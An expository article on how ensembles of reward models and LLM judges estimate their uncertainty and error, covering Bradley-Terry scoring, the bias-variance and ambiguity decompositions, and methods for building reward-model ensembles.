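# Uncertainty and error estimation in ensembles of learned reward models

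## What are reward models and automated graders, and what counts as an error?

Automated graders are systems that evaluate the output of AI models in place of people. Two widely used kinds are reward models and LLM judges. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human preferences or ratings to give each response a numerical score. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score, compare or classify responses. Developers use both kinds to train and evaluate language models. Every grader makes mistakes, so developers often run several and combine the results. Such a group is called an ensemble, or a panel when its members return categories instead of numbers. The members sometimes disagree, and their disagreement may show where scores are wrong without further grading. How useful it is depends on how the graders arrive at their scores and on what counts as an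 error, which is not straightforward to define.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Most people can tell which of two replies they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic steps: training a language model to follow users' questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, then optimising the language model against the reward model's ratings.

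*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes labelers picking the best of four texts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and released about 65,000 of these comparisons. They took a language model that could already write summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict the labelers' choices. Summaries from a small model optimised against this score beat the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

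What connects a score to a choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose y scores 1.5 and y′ scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would pick y. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeler's actual choice. This loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeler picked y, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeler picked y′, in which case the update moves the scores further. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and two reward models can give the same response different scores while predicting the same choice in every comparison.

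One can also read the formula as a model of noisy judgment. In the version described in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), each response has a fixed score, a random amount is added to it at every viewing, and the labeler picks the response with the higher total. If 70 of 100 people prefer y and all the votes go into training, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. This gap is the same whether the two responses are nearly equal in quality or people hold firm and opposite views about them. Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap. If the developer first reduces the votes to a majority label, as is common, the 70–30 pair enters the data as a plain win for y.

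### Judging from a prompt

An LLM judge needs no training on preferences for the task. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts off-the-shelf judges with scalar reward models, which take little compute to run but don't explain why one response is better. It also describes an intermediate type, the generative reward model, which writes an assessment before stating a preference.

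The prompt determines the form of the judge's answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks where the judge rates one output (is this comment toxic, yes or no?) from tasks where it compares two (win, tie or lose). The answer to both kinds of task is often a category, so arithmetic meant for scores may not work on it.

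Judges also differ from ordinary reward models in how repeatable they are. A reward model normally returns the same number for the same text, whereas a judge samples its words at random and can change its verdict on a second run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge at the standard sampling temperature of 1 was consistent with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. Running one judge repeatedly averages out its random variation but doesn't remove systematic biases, such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

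### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n selection: the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the user gets the top one. The language model doesn't change, but the responses that reach the user come from a different distribution. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the log of the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over responses from the new distribution. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound of ln n − (n−1)/n for best-of-n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Even a large increase in n therefore shifts the distribution only modestly.

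Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that it writes high-scoring responses in the first place. Nothing in the score itself limits how far the model travels, so developers subtract a penalty. In Stiennon and colleagues' version the quantity to maximise, for a response y to a prompt x, is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x)],

where π_new and π_start are the probabilities that the current and starting models assign to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that the new model is twenty times as likely to write as the old one loses 0.3 points. Averaged over the new model's responses, the log-ratio is the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term: it keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

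The penalty limits the damage from an inaccurate score but doesn't make the score more accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the model should move away from its starting point wherever the improvement is real. Both uses also search for high scores, so they tend to find responses that the grader overrates. Even if a grader's errors are random on typical text, they will be mostly upward on the highest-scoring responses. Enough of this selection leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

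Lambert now describes RLHF as one method alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works in domains where a procedure can check the answer. Learned graders remain important in other domains, where their scores are hardest to check.

### Why use several graders

One reason to combine graders is that averaging their scores cancels many of their mistakes if each grader makes different ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes the reasoning behind panels of LLM judges, which is that models from different providers, with different training data, should make different errors. Another reason is that disagreement between graders can warn of an unreliable score. If five reward models agree on one response and disagree on another, it seems sensible to trust the second score less, and a cautious developer can subtract a penalty for the disagreement.

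Eisenstein and colleagues show a real case of each outcome. In one, a reward model gave a good score to an off-topic reply, but other members of the ensemble lowered the combined score. In the other, every member gave a good score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the question, so the average was wrong and there was no disagreement to reveal the error. Whether ensembles work depends largely on how often all the graders make the same error.

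### Ignorance and disagreement

Scatter can have two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels, such as disagreement between people. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, splits the variance of a preference label in the standard way, into the variance of the predicted probability across plausible models (epistemic) and the average label variance within each model (aleatoric).

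Suppose two reward models fit the training data equally well, but on a new pair of responses one predicts that 90% of people will prefer y and the other predicts 50%. The average is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, of which 0.04 is epistemic and 0.17 aleatoric. If both had predicted 70%, the total would still be 0.21, but all of it would be aleatoric. The average prediction is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the spread between the models.

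*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives an example of epistemic uncertainty. Ten reward models trained on the same preference data scored the same responses, and the variance of their scores ranged from 3 to 14. The paper attributes this variance to limited data and the randomness of the optimisation. Training on more comparisons should reduce at least the part due to limited data.

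*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of aleatoric uncertainty. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators split, and more votes would measure the split more precisely but not remove it. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. They traced most of them to matters like length, complexity or a vague prompt, and found that plain error was a minor cause. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), repeated ratings of the same item often form clusters or opposing camps rather than scattering around a middle value, in which case the mean may describe nobody's opinion.

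The standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested poorly reflected these differences in annotators' judgments. One leading model of the time gave its favoured response an average win probability of 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed, and still gave 0.76 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, estimated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately in a setting where the truth was known. An LLM judge read short descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and predicted how each would fall. A statistical model then combined each prediction with up to ten real rolls. As rolls were added, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

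Unlike the randomness in a dice roll, the irreducible randomness in preferences isn't fixed. It depends on what the labelers know about the task and on the statistical model. If the necklace prompt had asked for a short answer, much of the disagreement would probably have disappeared. *RewardUQ* makes the common assumption that the reward is a fixed number and all the randomness is in the label, while other work treats the reward itself as random.

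### Four targets

Calling a grader wrong requires a target, the quantity it is meant to report. Researchers use four targets, and papers on graders do not always make clear which one applies.

- **An objectively correct answer.** A sum has a right result and a program passes its tests or fails them, whatever anyone thinks.
- **A latent true quality.** This is the fixed score in the Bradley-Terry story. Nobody observes it directly, and human judgments are noisy readings of it. The noise is considerable: Stiennon and colleagues took their own judgment of summaries as the standard, and agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.
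- **The majority human label.** The evaluator collects several votes and treats the winner as the answer. Guerdan and colleagues call this the gold-label assumption and describe it as the usual practice in validating LLM judges.
- **The distribution of human labels.** Here the split is itself the thing to predict, and a grader that correctly reports a divided public has made no error at all.

The last two can be applied to the same data. ChaosNLI contains sentence pairs with 100 human annotations each. In much of it, annotators decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Kohli scores judges on ChaosNLI against the majority label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses the full distribution of labels instead, and illustrates how this differs from using the majority label with an example where human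 votes split 60, 30 and 10%.

Suppose those votes are on whether "A man in a dripping coat stands in the doorway" entails "It is raining outside." Sixty annotators choose entailment, thirty neutral and ten contradiction. By strict logic the answer is neutral, since something other than rain could have wet the coat. The last column of the table gives the sum of squared differences between a verdict, counted as 100% on one label, and the annotators' shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

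| Grader's output | Strict logic | Latent true label, inferred from votes | Majority label | Squared distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | wrong | almost certainly right | right | 0.26 |
| Neutral | right | almost certainly wrong | wrong | 0.86 |
| Contradiction | wrong | almost certainly wrong | wrong | 1.26 |
| "60/30/10" | top label wrong | top label almost certainly right | top label right | 0 |

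The verdicts "neutral" and "contradiction" are equally bad when compared with the majority label, but "contradiction" is clearly worse when compared with the distribution of labels. No single verdict can do better than 0.26 against that distribution.

The latent-label column assumes that annotators err independently. If each annotator picks the true label with probability 0.6 and each wrong label with probability 0.2, sixty votes for entailment against thirty for neutral favour entailment by 3 to the power of 30, or about 200 trillion to one. Under strict logic, the correct label is still neutral. The calculation goes wrong because the sixty annotators shared a habit of reading wet coats as evidence of rain, so their errors were not independent. Graders can also share habits that lead them to make the same errors.

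The choice of target also affects which grader looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, using human ratings that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into a single option. They did not know what share of the raters who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. Assuming none would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched human decisions to allow or suppress a comment 61% of the time and Mistral Small 6%. Assuming 40% would, Sonnet matched 42% of the time and Mistral 100%. In both cases, Sonnet was the model selected for agreement with the majority label.

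Whether disagreement within a panel is a bad sign depends on the target. Suppose ten judges rate the wet-coat item, and six vote for entailment, three for neutral and one for contradiction. If the target is the majority label, four judges are wrong and the split is a useful warning. But the split exactly matches the distribution of human labels, so if that is the target, the panel has made no error, and a unanimous vote for entailment would have been wrong.

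## What do the bias-variance and ambiguity decompositions say about an ensemble's error?

When graders give numerical scores and the target is also a number, such as the latent quality of a response, the squared error of their average is exactly related to how much they disagree. Squared error is the squared distance between a score and the target. Researchers worked out most of the mathematics in the 1990s for small neural networks that predicted numerical values, but it applies equally to reward models and to LLM judges that give numerical scores.

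### Bias, variance and label noise

The earlier paper *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) splits a single model's expected squared error into parts with different causes.

Take one input, for instance a prompt together with a response. People would rate it differently, so let L be the label that a randomly chosen person would give, and let the target t be the average of all such labels. If a trained model gives the score f, then

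E[(f − L)²] = (f − t)² + E[(L − t)²],

where E is the average over labels. To derive this, write f − L as (f − t) + (t − L) and square it. The cross term, 2(f − t)(t − L), averages to zero because t is the mean of L. The quantity E[(L − t)²] is the label noise, which is the aleatoric part of the error.

The rest of the error, (f − t)², depends on which examples happened to be in the training data. Geman and colleagues therefore average over all the training sets of a given size that chance could have produced. Call this average E_D, and let m = E_D[f] be the average score that the resulting models would give. Writing f − t as (f − m) + (m − t) and squaring again gives

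E_D[(f − t)²] = (m − t)² + E_D[(f − m)²] + 2(m − t) · E_D[f − m].

The last term is zero because f averages to m. Putting the label noise back in,

expected squared error = label noise + bias² + variance.

The bias, m − t, is the difference between the average model and the target. The variance, E_D[(f − m)²], measures how far the models scatter around their average.

Suppose half of all people would rate a response 6 and the other half 8, so the target is 7. Half of the possible training sets produce a model that scores the response 4, and the other half produce one that scores it 6. The label noise is 1, the bias is −2 and the variance is 1, so the expected squared error is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

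Lowering the bias often raises the variance. Geman and colleagues illustrate this with two extremes. A model that returns the same curve whatever its training data has no variance, but probably a large bias. A model that passes through every training label has no bias at those points, but it reproduces their noise, so its variance there equals the variance of the label noise.

The expectation in the bias-variance decomposition is over possible training sets. A developer with one reward model has a single draw from this distribution and cannot estimate the variance. An ensemble provides several draws, which need not come from different data. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the average can be over anything random in training, such as a network's initial weights. However, the spread among these draws shows only the variance, not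 the bias. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) counts both as epistemic uncertainty and observes that ensemble methods mainly measure the variance.

### The ambiguity decomposition

For an ensemble that already exists, there is a simpler identity that involves no imagined training sets. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it in a few lines. Let the members' scores for one input be f₁, …, f_M, with mean f̄. For any member i,

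f_i − t = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − t).

Squaring both sides gives

(f_i − t)² = (f_i − f̄)² + (f̄ − t)² + 2(f_i − f̄)(f̄ − t).

Now average over the members. The factor f̄ − t is the same for all of them, and the differences f_i − f̄ average to zero because f̄ is the mean. The cross term therefore disappears:

average of (f_i − t)² = average of (f_i − f̄)² + (f̄ − t)².

The average of (f_i − f̄)² is the ambiguity. Rearranging gives

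(f̄ − t)² = average of (f_i − t)² − average of (f_i − f̄)²,

or, in words, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the members minus the ambiguity. Krogh and Vedelsby proved this for weighted averages too, provided that the weights are positive and sum to one.

The ambiguity decomposition is the bias-variance identity applied to a finite set of models. Wood and colleagues show this by replacing the random training set with a random choice among M trained models, each with probability 1/M. The expectation E_D then becomes an average over the members, and the average model m becomes the ensemble mean f̄. The squared bias becomes the ensemble's squared error, and the variance becomes the ambiguity. Because the ensemble's error takes the place of the bias, the scatter of the members does not reveal it.

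The derivation doesn't assume that the members are independent or well trained, and it holds for any list of numbers and any t. It does require squared error and a mean. Wood and colleagues point out that people often wrongly cite the result as the reason why all ensembles work. Suppose three members score a response 6, 7 and 8, the target is 7, and a cautious developer uses the lowest score instead of the mean. The squared error is then 1, higher than the members' average of 2/3. Similar identities exist for some other measures of error, including the logistic loss used in Bradley-Terry reward models. Wood, Mu and Brown (2022) derive one for that loss in *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, and it still uses the plain average of the scores.

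The ambiguity also means little unless the reward models share a common scale, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. If one model scores two responses 1.5 and 0.5 and another scores them 11.5 and 10.5, the ambiguity is 25 for each response, even though both models predict the same preference probability. Applying the decomposition to the difference between the two responses' scores avoids this problem. The difference is 1 for both models, so the ambiguity is zero.

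### The same disagreement with different errors

The scores 6, 7 and 8 have a mean of 7 and an ambiguity of (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The table shows the ensemble's error for two possible targets.

| | Target is 7 | Target is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' squared errors | 1, 0, 1 | 4, 9, 16 |
| Average of these | 2/3 | 9 2/3 |
| Ambiguity | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Squared error of the ensemble | 0 | 9 |

The ensemble's error is the average error of its members minus the ambiguity. The ambiguity can be computed from the members' scores alone, but the average error also requires the targets, so a developer who has only the scores cannot tell whether the ensemble's error is high or low.

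The ambiguity is a lower bound on the members' average squared error, because the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative. Krogh and Vedelsby conclude that an input with high ambiguity always has a high average member error, but low ambiguity does not imply low error. The bound does not apply to the error of the members' mean. For example, scores of 0, 7 and 14 have an ambiguity of about 33, so at least one member must be badly wrong, but their mean is exactly right if the target is 7.

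It also follows that the ensemble mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members, though it can be larger than the best member's. If the target is 8, the ensemble's squared error is 1, while the member that scored 8 has no error. Identifying the best member requires labels.

### Shared and individual error

Averaging helps most when the members make different mistakes. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, express this through the covariance between members, which is positive when two members tend to err in the same direction across training runs. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, trace an equivalent formula to Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios. Holding many shares reduces risk only to the extent that their prices do not move together.

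To derive the formula, treat the ensemble as a single model with a bias and a variance of its own. Its bias is B, the average of the members' biases. Its variance is the variance of a mean, which is the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of members, including each member with itself, divided by M². The M self-pairs contribute the average variance V, and the other M(M − 1) pairs contribute the average covariance C. Leaving out label noise, which would add a constant,

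expected squared error of the ensemble = B² + V/M + (1 − 1/M) · C.

As M grows, V/M shrinks towards zero and the error approaches B² + C. Adding more members of the same kind does not remove this shared error. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* (1994) notes that the covariance term vanishes if the members learn from independent data sets.

The reward models in an ensemble often share their training data. If two of them differ only in their random seeds, an unlucky sample of preferences will push both scores the same way. C is then the variance that comes from the choice of data, and V − C is the variance that comes from the seeds. For example, the ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* all learned from one dataset, so the spread of their scores could not include the error due to that particular sample of preferences.

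Brown and colleagues also worked out how the ambiguity relates to these quantities. If all members have the same expected score, their result simplifies to

expected ambiguity = (1 − 1/M)(V − C).

The ambiguity does not include the bias, and its covariance term is subtracted. It therefore measures only the individual error, the part that averaging can reduce. The next table compares two kinds of ensemble, one with a covariance of 0 and the other with a covariance of 3. The members of both have a bias of 1 and a variance of 4, so they are equally accurate.

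| Members | Expected error, C = 0 | Expected ambiguity, C = 0 | Expected error, C = 3 | Expected ambiguity, C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 4.05 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The error and the ambiguity always add up to 5, the expected error of a single member. With twenty members, the ensemble that disagrees less has more than three times the error of the other. When two ensembles have equally accurate members, averaging removes more of the error in the one whose members disagree more. Disagreement can still be a warning when comparing inputs scored by the same ensemble, because the members are not equally accurate on every input, and more disagreement may well mark the input where they are worse. Using ambiguity this way relies on the members' errors growing faster than their disagreement as inputs get harder.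 The algebra doesn't guarantee this, so experiments have to test it.

Members' biases can also cancel. If one member is 2 too high on average and another is 2 too low, each has a squared bias of 4 but their average has none. Wood and colleagues show that this benefit requires members with different expected scores. Models of the same family that differ only in a random draw all have the same bias, so averaging them does not reduce it. This favours mixing different kinds of grader, although their biases may still be in the same direction.

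### Why more disagreement may not help

Making the members disagree more can increase the ensemble's error. The decomposition subtracts the ambiguity from the average member error, but changing one score changes both terms. Suppose the target is 7 and the member that scored 8 now scores 11. The ambiguity rises from 2/3 to 4 2/3, but the average member error rises from 2/3 to 5 2/3, so the ensemble's squared error rises from 0 to 1. Brown and colleagues show that the expected member error and the expected ambiguity both include the members' scatter around the expected ensemble score. Increasing this scatter raises both terms by the same amount, so the increases cancel in the ensemble's error. According to Wood and colleagues, diversity helps on the condition that the members' average bias and variance stay fixed.

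Adding members of the same kind to an ensemble leaves their average bias and variance unchanged, so any improvement comes from the ambiguity. Wood and colleagues observed this on Californian house prices with bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. Their members were decision trees with at most eight levels, and the squared error fell from 0.47 for a single tree to 0.35 for thirty. When they instead fixed the ensemble at ten trees and varied the depth, the average bias, average variance and ambiguity all changed, so the ambiguity alone no longer explained the change in error.

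Thirty trees of unlimited depth did better still, with an error of 0.30, nearly all of which was the average bias of about 0.28. The researchers measured this bias against recorded prices, so it also includes label noise. The deeper trees had a higher variance, but averaging removed almost all of it. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh (1995) solved a simple model of linear learners exactly and found similarly that large ensembles do better with members that overfit their data.

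It is also possible to train for disagreement directly. Brown and colleagues analysed a method called negative correlation learning, which in effect minimises

average member error − κ · ambiguity.

When κ is 0, each network trains independently. When κ is 1, the objective is the ensemble's error, and the networks train as one large model. Above 1, the networks could lower the objective without limit by spreading their predictions around a fixed mean, which would not improve the ensemble.

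Brown and colleagues use an example to show why an intermediate value can help. One of five networks outputs 8, the target is 4 and the ensemble mean is 3. Training that network on its own error would pull it towards 4, but reaching 4 would lower the mean to 2.2, further from the target. The ensemble would benefit if the network instead moved even further above 4. On a chemistry dataset, the method reduced the squared error of twelve networks from 0.77 to 0.59 compared with training them separately. On Boston house prices, however, it did significantly worse than both bagging and boosting, which trains members in sequence to correct earlier mistakes.

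### Estimating the error from a few labels

Although the ambiguity cannot give the ensemble's error alone, it reduces the work that labels have to do. Krogh and Vedelsby average the decomposition over many inputs:

ensemble error = average member error − average ambiguity.

Unlabelled inputs are usually cheap, so a developer can measure the average ambiguity as precisely as needed. Only the average member error requires labels.

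The split also lets researchers estimate an ensemble's error without setting aside test examples from the whole ensemble, which would leave less data for every member. Each member still needs to be tested on examples it did not see in training, so Krogh and Vedelsby held out different examples for each one. In one version of their experiment, five small networks learned a square wave, a function that jumps between two values, from 200 labelled points. Each network trained on 160 points and was tested on the other 40, with no overlap between test sets, so every point helped train four networks and test the fifth. No point was new to the whole ensemble, but Krogh and Vedelsby could still estimate the ensemble's error by averaging the five test errors and subtracting the ambiguity. Over twelve runs with each of several test-set sizes, the estimates agreed well with the true error, measured on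 1,000 random inputs.

They had also hoped that training on different subsets would increase the ambiguity enough to make the ensemble more accurate, but the evidence for this was weak. The error with 40 points held out was about the same as with none, and in other set-ups holding points out could raise or lower the error.

The same data can improve the weights in the average. The ensemble's error depends on each member's own error, which takes labels to estimate, and on how the members' outputs vary together, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby chose the weights that minimised the estimated error, and this noticeably improved the ensemble. Some members can get a weight of zero because they are inaccurate or add too little to the others. Sollich and Krogh add that the error estimate becomes biased if the developer also uses it to tune the weights.

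The average member error and the ambiguity must be measured on the same kind of input. Suppose the average member error is 3 and the ambiguity is 1 on ordinary responses, which gives an ensemble error of 2. If the ambiguity on a new set of responses is 4, subtracting it from the old member error gives −1, which is impossible. The members must be less accurate on the new responses, but measuring how much less requires new labels. The mistake is harder to notice when the ambiguity stays low on the new responses, because the estimate then looks plausible even if the members' errors have grown.

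### Choosing what to label

Krogh and Vedelsby also used disagreement to choose which inputs to label. Earlier researchers had developed query by committee for classification, a method that trains several models on the same labelled data and then requests labels for inputs where the models disagree. Krogh and Vedelsby extended it to numerical outputs by choosing the input with the highest ambiguity. Ambiguity is a lower bound on the members' average error, so high ambiguity guarantees that some members are wrong at that input and that a label there will give them something to correct.

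They tested this with five networks and the square wave again. Each run began with a single labelled point. At every step, the program drew 800 random inputs and added the one with the highest ambiguity, with its label, to the training set. Other runs added randomly chosen inputs instead. Over 40 runs of each kind at every training-set size, selecting inputs by ambiguity led to significantly lower error and less variation between runs.

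In the earlier experiment with 200 labelled points, ambiguity tracked error closely but not perfectly across inputs. Choosing which inputs to label by their ambiguity helps less where the members share an error. For example, every reward model in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble overrated one long-winded reply, which would have had low ambiguity and so a low priority for labelling. Labels chosen this way are also unsuitable for estimating the average member error, because they come from inputs where the members do unusually badly or at least disagree unusually often. A developer who wants both better training data and an unbiased error estimate therefore needs a separate batch of labels on randomly chosen inputs, which can also reveal some of the shared errors.

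## How do reward-model ensembles measure their uncertainty, and does it track their errors?

Krogh and Vedelsby trained each of their small networks from scratch, so the members had little in common besides their data. A reward model usually starts from a large pretrained language model, and pretraining costs too much to repeat for every member. Most developers therefore introduce differences between members at a later stage. How early they do this determines what the ensemble costs and which errors disagreement between its members can reveal.

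### Making the members differ

The most thorough method is to repeat the pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task at each size. On held-out data of the kind they were trained on, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On less familiar text, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than models from the same run.

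Starting every member from the same pretrained model saves compute. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each member a new, randomly initialised final layer and then fine-tuned the whole network. They also bootstrapped the data by giving each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, separately for each member. Each member learned from about half of the comparisons, and any two members shared about a quarter of the full dataset. Because the members train on different data, the spread of their predictions can reflect some of the error that comes from an unlucky sample of preferences.

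Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) further reduces the resources an ensemble needs. It keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it, BA, the product of two much thinner matrices. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built five-member ensembles this way in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They trained 4.53% of the parameters in a 350-million-parameter model and 1.25% in a 7-billion-parameter model. B starts at zero, so at first no member's correction has any effect. Zhai and colleagues found the resulting uncertainty estimates unsatisfactory and suspected that the members were too alike.

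To remedy this, they stacked the members' A matrices and added a training term that favours a high nuclear norm for the stack, which is easier to optimise than rank. If all members had learned the same matrix, the stack would have no higher rank than one of them. With this term, the larger model's accuracy on dialogue data rose from 71.0% to 72.0%, but the smaller model's accuracy on summaries stayed at 69.7%.

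Members can also share the entire network except for the last step, the "head" that turns the network's internal summary of a response into a score. *RewardUQ* tests ensembles of 20 heads, each a small two-layer network, with an optional penalty that keeps every head close to its own random starting weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses ten linear heads on one 2-billion-parameter model. This ensemble takes up 9.34 GB, whereas ten full copies of the model would have taken up about 90 GB. The heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Training the original model took 51 hours on four GPUs, and training the heads took another 7.

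Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. It switches off randomly selected internal values, records the score, and repeats this with other random selections. *RewardUQ* uses 20 selections on a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The implied score of a response is proportional to the log of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

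| Method | What differs between members | Training needed for M members | Work to score one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds | everything except the design and the preference data | M pretrainings and M fine-tunings | M full passes |
| Fine-tuning seeds | initial final layer, randomness of training | M fine-tunings | M full passes |
| Bootstrapped data | the above, plus the comparisons seen | M fine-tunings | M full passes |
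| LoRA adapters | small corrections throughout the network | M small fine-tunings | M full passes |
| Separate heads | the last step only | one fine-tuning or none, plus M heads | one pass and M heads |
| Dropout before the last layer | which internal values are switched off | one fine-tuning | one pass, last layer repeated |

### A Bayesian linear head

It is also possible to estimate uncertainty from a single linear head, by working out which other heads would have been compatible with the training data. Let z be the embedding of a response, the list of numbers that the network computes just before scoring it. The head multiplies these numbers by weights θ and adds them up, so the score is θ·z. The Bayesian method begins with a normal distribution over the weights, centred on zero, and narrows it using the comparisons. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of a score is

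u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how narrow the starting distribution is.

Suppose embeddings have only two entries, λ is 1, and the two responses in each of 99 training pairs differ by 1 in the first entry and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100), or 0.1. A response with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because the training pairs contain no information about the second entry.

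H does not depend on which response people preferred, because swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves each term unchanged. As a result, u is the same whether ninety-nine labels all agree or contradict each other. The usual formula also weights each pair by how close the model's scores for the two responses are, but *RewardUQ* omits this weighting so that H takes little compute to update as new labels arrive. Both versions treat the embedding as fixed. If the network represents a padded answer and a thorough one in the same way, the head cannot distinguish them, and u does not reflect the problem.

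The method adds very little computation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives the total as one pass through the network plus a matrix-vector product. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, the product takes about 4 million multiplications, compared with billions for the pass.

### From scores to an interval

Let r₁, …, r_M be the members' scores for one response. The ensemble's score is their mean r̄, and the usual measure of uncertainty is their standard deviation:

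u = √[ Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (M − 1) ].

Apart from dividing by M − 1 instead of M, this is the square root of the ambiguity. The confidence bounds are

upper = r̄ + c·u and lower = r̄ − c·u,

where the developer chooses c. Three members that score a response 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so with c = 2 the interval runs from 0 to 4. *RewardUQ* uses c = 2 for heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head, since nothing guarantees that the different methods produce a u on the same scale.

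Bounds on two scores also give bounds on the probability that people prefer y to y′:

highest = sigmoid(upper(y) − lower(y′)), lowest = sigmoid(lower(y) − upper(y′)).

When an ensemble has few members, u is a rough estimate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation calculated from three members' scores is typically off by nearly half, compared with about a tenth for 42 members.

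### The zero-point problem

The zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary and can differ between prompts, because labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues write it as C(x), where x is the prompt. Preference training does not determine C(x), so each ensemble member may have a different value for it.

For example, suppose one member scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. Both members score the first response 1 point higher, so both predict that 73% of people will choose it. But the mean scores are 3.5 and 2.5, with a standard deviation of 3.5 for each response. With c = 2, the bounds on the preference probability therefore run from almost 0 to almost 1, which suggests complete uncertainty about which response is better.

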